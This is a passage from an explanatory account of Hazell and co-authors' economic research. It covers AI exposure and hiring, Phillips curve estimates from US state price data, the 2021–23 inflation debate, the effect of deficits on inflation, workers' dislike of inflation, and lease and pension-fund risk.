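Some evidence seems to contradict the paper. A 2020 study by Tania Babina and colleagues found that firms investing in AI grew faster than other firms. Hazell and his co-authors found a similar pattern in their own data. When an establishment's AI vacancies grew by 10% more, its other vacancies grew by about 7% more, or 3% more when the comparison was between establishments in the same firm.

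Both findings can be true if successful firms are more likely to invest in AI. Babina and colleagues also reported that AI investment was stronger among firms with more cash, higher markups and more research spending. This is why Hazell and his co-authors relied on exposure based on the earlier mix of jobs. Their method still assumes that exposed and unexposed workplaces would have followed similar paths without AI.

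In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues combined their two main estimates to estimate how AI adoption of this kind affects hiring. Within firms, an extra standard deviation of exposure was associated with 16.53% more AI vacancies and 4.81% fewer non-AI vacancies. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 0.3, so 10% more AI adoption is associated with about 3% less non-AI hiring.

AI vacancies grew enormously between 2010 and 2018, by 218 log points in finance, or almost ninefold. Applying the 0.3 to all of that growth would imply a huge loss of jobs. But the team attributed only 1.6% of the growth to AI replacing tasks, because exposure explained about that much of the variation in AI hiring between establishments:

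218 × 1.6% × 0.3 ≈ 1%

By this rough calculation, AI reduced other hiring in finance by about 1% over the period, and by slightly less in manufacturing. The authors advised caution because the 1.6% could be too high or too low and the calculation ignores knock-on effects elsewhere in the economy. The result also applies only to AI that firms adopt to do existing tasks. A company that uses AI to launch a new product might hire more people, and the exposure indices would largely miss that kind of use.

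### No clear effect on the wider economy

Falling vacancies at workplaces exposed to AI need not mean fewer jobs overall, because other employers may hire the workers those workplaces no longer need. The team looked for wider effects in government data and found none on employment. Within local labor markets, an extra standard deviation of exposure on Felten and colleagues' index was associated with industry employment growth that was 0.05 percentage points a year lower between 2010 and 2016. The standard error was 0.08, which makes a total employment loss of more than about 1.2% over the period unlikely. However, those data end before most of the AI hiring. Data on occupations run to 2018 and also show no fall in employment.

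The evidence on wages is less clear. According to the text, wage growth did not differ between more and less exposed occupations. But in the paper's table, an extra standard deviation of exposure on Felten and colleagues' index was associated with wage growth 0.17 percentage points lower each year from 2010 to 2018, or about 1.4% over eight years. The standard error is 0.06, and the estimate is marked as highly significant in the 2021 slides.

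The other two indices show nothing similar, and with 27 estimates in the table, one or two would probably be statistically significant by chance. The paper suggests chance as the explanation for another surprising estimate in the table, faster employment growth in exposed occupations from 2007 to 2010, but doesn't discuss the wage estimate. The wage estimate is weak evidence that AI lowered pay, but it is enough to make "no effect on wages" too strong a description.

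The slides end with a "summary judgment" from all four authors that AI "is replacing humans in a subset of tasks" but had not yet had a detectable effect on the labor market as a whole. *AI and Jobs*, the 2020 working paper by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, had said much the same. The published version is a little more careful, describing the patterns as consistent with AI replacing human skills. The team's column *AI and jobs*, on the economics site VoxEU, adds that the number of jobs AI displaces depends partly on the choices of businesses and society.

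### Hiring since generative AI

The job advertisements end in October 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. AI then mostly classified images, made predictions from data or processed text in narrow ways. The authors warned that their findings could not show whether later systems would replace or complement people.

Brynjolfsson, who helped create the third index, studied the subject again with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025). They used payroll records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After controlling for changes affecting each firm as a whole, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same highly exposed occupations had held steady or grown. The number of jobs adjusted more than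 pay did.

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used a method closer to that of Hazell and his co-authors. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), they identified American firms that had adopted generative AI from job advertisements for people to integrate it into the business. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer people, not because more left. Senior employment kept growing. An average over all workers could hide such a change, and the 2022 paper did not separate junior from senior jobs.

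By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours in Denmark through 2024. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys about chatbot use to government records for 11 exposed occupations. Their estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Denmark's labor market differs from America's, though, and young workers could have had larger losses even if the average effect was small.

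The American studies are consistent with the 2022 paper's finding that firms cut back on hiring before any effect is visible in the wider economy. They cannot confirm its estimates, because the technology is different and the timing overlaps with higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic. All three studies also predate the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

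## Unemployment, inflation and what inflation costs workers

In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation. Unemployment rose by about five percentage points between 1979 and 1982, and inflation soon fell. In *The slope of the Phillips Curve*, Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022) concluded that inflation fell mostly because people came to expect lower inflation in the long run. Many economists had taken the episode as evidence of a steep Phillips curve, meaning that unemployment has a strong effect on inflation, but Hazell and his colleagues concluded that the curve was already fairly flat. The detailed results come from an April 2021 draft (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) with the same title and nearly the same abstract.

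### Why national figures mislead

The economists James Stock and Mark Watson compared yearly changes in US inflation with the gap between unemployment and its normal rate. For each point that unemployment was above normal, inflation fell over the year by an average of 0.67 points in 1960–83, but only 0.03 points in 2000–2019. In the Great Recession, unemployment climbed about as high as it had under Volcker, yet inflation fell much less. Some economists wondered whether the Phillips curve had disappeared.

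Stock and Watson's comparison assumes that people simply expect last year's inflation to continue. Hazell and his co-authors started from the standard modern version of the curve, which lets expectations move for other reasons:

πₜ = β × Eₜπₜ₊₁ − κ × (uₜ − uₜⁿ) + νₜ

Here πₜ is inflation in quarter t, Eₜπₜ₊₁ is the inflation that people expect next quarter, uₜ is unemployment, uₜⁿ is its normal rate, and νₜ stands for supply shocks such as a jump in oil prices. The weight on the future, β, is close to 1 (the researchers used 0.99), and κ is the slope. Next quarter's expected inflation depends on the quarter after that, and so on. Substituting repeatedly gives:

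πₜ = −κ × (expected sum of ũ from now on, discounted by β) + Eₜπ∞ + ωₜ

where ũ is the gap between unemployment and its long-run level, Eₜπ∞ is the inflation that people expect in the long run, and ωₜ collects the supply shocks. Nothing multiplies Eₜπ∞, so it feeds into inflation one for one. If people stop believing that the central bank will tolerate 8% inflation and start believing in 4%, inflation falls by four points even if unemployment never moves.

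Under Volcker, unemployment rose while long-run inflation expectations fell. A simple comparison of unemployment and inflation attributes the effects of both to unemployment alone, so the Phillips curve looks steeper than it is. From about 1998, long-run expectations stayed close to 2%, so the bias disappeared and the curve seemed to flatten.

Supply shocks, which push unemployment and inflation up together, cause the opposite error. A good central bank makes this worse for researchers, because if it offsets every swing in demand, only the supply shocks remain in the national figures. Economists have tried to control for expectations using surveys and forecasts, but an earlier review found that reasonable choices of data and method produced slopes centered roughly on zero, about as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one.

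### Comparing states in the same quarter

All US states share one central bank, so a change in beliefs about its long-run policy should affect inflation in Texas and Illinois equally. Suppose inflation starts at 8% in both states and such a change lowers it by two points. Unemployment also rises by three points in Texas and one in Illinois, and inflation ends up at 5.4% in Texas and 5.8% in Illinois. On average, inflation falls by 2.4 points while unemployment rises by two, which suggests a slope of 1.2. But unemployment rises by two points more in Texas than in Illinois, and inflation falls by only 0.4 points more, so the true slope is 0.2.

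The researchers made this comparison for all the states they could use:

πᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ − κ × Σⱼ βʲuᵢ,ₜ₊ⱼ − λ × Σⱼ βʲpᵢ,ₜ₊ⱼ + error

The state fixed effect αᵢ removes permanent differences between states. The time fixed effect γₜ removes whatever all states share in a given quarter, including long-run expectations and national supply shocks. The first sum adds up unemployment in state i over the current quarter and the next 20, using actual unemployment in place of what people expected. In the second sum, p is the price of local goods and services relative to other prices, and λ is its effect. Local prices that are already high tend to rise more slowly.

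The left-hand side is inflation in non-tradeables, such as restaurant meals, which people buy where they are produced. If a company charges the same price for a phone everywhere, unemployment in Texas can't change the price there relative to other states, however steep the national curve is, so including phones would make the curve look too flat. In the team's model of two regions with a common currency, the slope for non-tradeables equals the national slope, so the researchers can use state data to estimate it. This equality depends on some strong simplifications. For example, workers in the model never move to the other region, and becoming richer doesn't make them want to work less.

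State price indices of this kind did not exist, so the team built them from the individual prices that the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects for the national consumer price index. The data run from 1978 to 2018, with a 26-month gap in the late 1980s. The researchers followed the price of the same item, such as a two-liter bottle of Diet Coke, in the same shop, and averaged the price changes by type of product and state. The Bureau may fill in a missing price from other regions, but the team did not, because doing so would blur the differences between states. Non-tradeables made up about 44% of consumer spending apart from housing.

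Local supply shocks could still distort the comparison. The researchers therefore built an instrument, a variable meant to capture only changes in demand:

demand in state i = Σₓ (industry x's usual share of jobs in state i) × (three-year job growth in industry x in other states)

The sum covers industries that sell across state lines. An oil boom, for example, raises pay in Texas and brings more customers to its restaurants. The method assumes that the boom does not also raise other restaurant costs more in Texas than in Illinois. The team also tried using unemployment a year earlier instead. Both approaches gave a κ of 0.0062 for the whole period, with standard errors of 0.0025 and 0.0028.

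### How flat is the curve?

Splitting the data around 1990 shows how much the time fixed effects matter. The table gives κ, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Method | 1978–1990 | 1991–2018 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier unemployment, no time fixed effects | 0.0278 (0.0025) | 0.0002 (0.0017) |
| Earlier unemployment, with time fixed effects | 0.0107 (0.0080) | 0.0050 (0.0040) |
| Demand instrument, with time fixed effects | 0.0109 (0.0062) | 0.0055 (0.0028) |

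The curve seems to become more than 100 times flatter without time fixed effects, but its slope falls by only about half when they are included, and that fall is not statistically significant. Neither of the early estimates is precise enough to distinguish from zero at the usual 5% level. In slides from the same month, Hazell and colleagues give a smaller standard error, 0.0048, for the early estimate with the demand instrument, which would make that estimate significant.

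These slopes look tiny partly because κ measures the effect of one quarter's unemployment on one quarter's inflation. Unemployment usually stays high for a while, and firms take that into account when they set prices. In the national data, one extra point of unemployment now goes with a discounted total of 6.16 over the current and next 20 quarters. Rents also respond about four times as strongly as other local prices, with a κ of 0.0243, and make up 42% of core inflation, which excludes food and energy. Hazell and colleagues combined these figures, multiplying by four to convert quarterly inflation to annual:

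4 × (0.58 × 0.0062 + 0.42 × 0.0243) × 6.16 ≈ 0.34

One extra percentage point of unemployment lowers annual core inflation by about a third of a point if long-run inflation expectations don't change. About three-quarters of that effect comes from rents. An effect of this size fits national inflation since 1990 fairly well, so the small fall in inflation during the Great Recession was roughly what one should have expected.

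The curve fits the early 1980s less well. Core inflation fell from 10% in 1981 to 4% in 1986. Forecasters' long-run expectations fell from about 8% to 4%, which accounts for two-thirds of the drop. Using the slightly steeper pre-1990 slope, Hazell and his co-authors calculated that the five-point rise in unemployment lowered inflation by only about two points. Actual inflation was still far above what the curve predicted for those years, and they thought supply shocks such as higher oil prices were the natural explanation.

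The two-point figure depends on uncertain estimates of the early slope and of how rents respond to unemployment. The top of the 95% range for the early slope is about 0.026, nearly as steep as the estimate without time fixed effects, but even that slope gives only about three points in the same formula, half of the fall. The rent estimate is a bigger worry because it comes from 2001–17 and accounts for more than half of the two points. If rents reacted more strongly to unemployment in 1980, the direct effect was larger.

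The conclusion also doesn't mean Volcker could have avoided the recession. Hazell and his co-authors suggest that people may have expected lower inflation because Volcker accepted very high unemployment and kept his job. The slides add that explaining how a central bank makes itself credible is "not a strong suit of economists".

### Did the inflation of 2021–23 break the curve?

Annual US inflation, measured by the price index for consumer spending, rose from around 2% before the pandemic to almost 7%. If the Phillips curve is flat, low unemployment can't explain that rise. With a slope of 0.34, unemployment one percentage point below normal adds only about a third of a point to inflation. Long-run inflation expectations hardly moved, so they don't explain the rise either. Benigno and Eggertsson (2023) pointed out in *It's Baaack* that the Cleveland Fed's measure of expected inflation over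 five years never went above 2.5% during the surge.

Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argued that the Phillips curve is fairly flat when there are fewer vacancies than unemployed workers and steep when there are more, which they call a labor shortage. Since 1960, vacancies have outnumbered unemployed workers only in the late 1960s and around the pandemic, and inflation surged both times. Both episodes fall outside the 1978–2018 data that Hazell and his co-authors used.

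In their theory, employers outbid each other when workers are scarce, but pay falls little when workers are plentiful. Hazell and Taska found a similar asymmetry in the pay of new hires, so Hazell's wage research lends some support to a theory that competes with his flat curve. In a later paper, *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves*, Benigno and Eggertsson again proposed replacing the standard curve with one made of two straight segments.

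Hazell discussed *It's Baaack* at a conference in Reykjavík in May 2024. He called the bent curve a plausible reading of the data, in part because a slope estimated only on 1965–70 fits inflation in 2021–24. But he thought a straight, flat curve was also plausible, for two reasons.

The first concerns whose inflation expectations to use. In a comment on a paper by Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier, Hazell (2024) repeated their main exercise. He estimated a flat Phillips curve on data from 1984 to mid-2020, using energy prices and households' inflation expectations for the next year, then used it to predict inflation after 2020. The predictions closely matched the surge. When he instead used expectations from professional forecasters or financial markets, the predictions were about two percentage points too low throughout 2021.

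Hazell prefers household expectations because firms' expectations are the ones that matter in theory, and ordinary people run most firms. Firms' own expectations rose even more than households'. However, households may have expected more inflation because they could already see prices rising. Their expectations would then track inflation without being its main cause, and Hazell acknowledged that his simple estimates ignore this kind of problem. Chodorow-Reich (2024), who also commented on the paper by Beaudry and colleagues, accepted that supply shocks can raise expectations but was less convinced that this was the dominant cause of the inflation.

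Hazell's second reason is that a steep curve may predict too much inflation. Congress passed stimulus worth 13% of GDP in December 2020 and March 2021. A rough estimate of its effect is:

effect on inflation = slope in terms of output × spending multiplier × stimulus as a share of GDP

Hazell put the stimulus's effect on inflation at about 2.2 percentage points, assuming a flat slope of 0.08 and a multiplier of 2, which means that each dollar of stimulus eventually raises output by two dollars. Estimates of the bent curve make it about ten times steeper in a labor shortage, which would imply an effect of 22 points. Actual inflation in 2022 was about 6.4%.

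This is a useful check, but it doesn't rule out the bent curve. Hazell recognized that a multiplier of 2 is high, and a smaller one would lower the prediction. The calculation also applies the steep slope to the whole stimulus, although the curve is steep only while θ is above 1. The surge therefore doesn't overturn the estimates for 1978–2018, but those estimates can't show what happens in a labor shortage, because the period had none.

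The dispute affects what central banks should do. If the curve is flat, their main task is to keep inflation expectations under control. If it steepens when labor is scarce, they should watch for labor shortages, and can lower inflation by ending one without raising unemployment much. Inflation could fall without a deep recession in either case, so a soft landing alone doesn't show which view is right.

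### How much did deficits add?

Even with a flat curve, a big enough stimulus could raise inflation noticeably. Hazell and Stephan Hobler, also at LSE, went on to measure this effect in *Do Deficits Cause Inflation?* (2025). The stimulus coincided with the pandemic, supply bottlenecks and higher oil prices, which made its effect hard to isolate, so they studied a single piece of news, the Georgia Senate runoffs of January 2021. Democrats won both seats and with them control of the Senate, which made more stimulus likely.

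Hazell and Hobler used investment banks' forecasts to measure how much the result raised expected deficits, and asset prices to measure how much it raised expected inflation. Other causes of inflation had little chance to change over such a short time. They estimated that extra deficits worth 1% of GDP raise the price level by 0.19% over two years, and that the 2021 deficits caused around a third of the inflation of 2021–22.

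In slides from July 2025, Hazell and Hobler cite Robert Barro and Francesco Bianchi among the economists who found deficits important, and Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard among those who did not. The Georgia result is only one event, and it also changed the outlook for taxes and regulation. The method measures what investors expected rather than what happened. If investors underestimated the effect of the stimulus, as they underestimated inflation generally in 2021, the true effect was larger than the estimate.

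### Why workers dislike inflation

Hazell, João Guerreiro, Chen Lian and Christina Patterson argued that checking whether pay keeps up with prices, as economists usually do, misses part of how inflation hurts workers, because pay doesn't keep up by itself. In July 2025 slides for *Why Do Workers Dislike Inflation?*, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) listed some of the things workers do to get a raise, which they call conflict, such as having tough conversations with the boss, going on strike or seeking offers from other firms.

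In a 2025 *Econometrica* paper, Guerreiro and colleagues modeled workers who decide whether a raise is worth a conflict with their employer. Suppose inflation will cut the buying power of a worker's pay by 3% unless the worker confronts the employer, and the worker would find the confrontation about as bad as losing 3% of pay. If the worker confronts the employer and gets the raise, no loss appears in the statistics, but the worker is no better off than if they had accepted the 3% cut.

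Higher inflation pushes people like this into conflict, since those who found it easy were already asking for raises and those who hate it still won't ask. That is why, in the model, the extra raises workers win by fighting more often do not make them better off. The right measure of the harm is how far inflation would have eroded pay if workers had not fought harder, so inflation can harm workers even when their pay keeps up with prices. The argument works best for modest rises in inflation, because a large rise would also push some workers into conflict who clearly gain from it.

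### Leases and pension funds

Hazell has also worked on finance. His study of the natural rate, with Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Atif Mian, uses British lease extensions, whose value depends on how heavily buyers discount the distant future. If buyers discount it by 2% a year, after allowing for rising rents, adding 90 years to a lease with 70 left makes a flat worth about 27% more. If they discount it by 4%, the flat is worth about 6% more. Comparing the prices of extended and unextended leases is therefore a way to estimate long-run rates of return. Hazell released *LASH Risk and Interest Rates* in May 2024, together with Laura Alfaro, Saleem Bahaj, Robert Czech and Ioana Neamțu. LASH, or "liquidity after solvency hedging", risk can arise when a pension fund protects itself against falling interest rates with contracts that require it to pay out cash when rates rise. Higher rates improve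 the fund's long-term finances, but it can still run short of cash.
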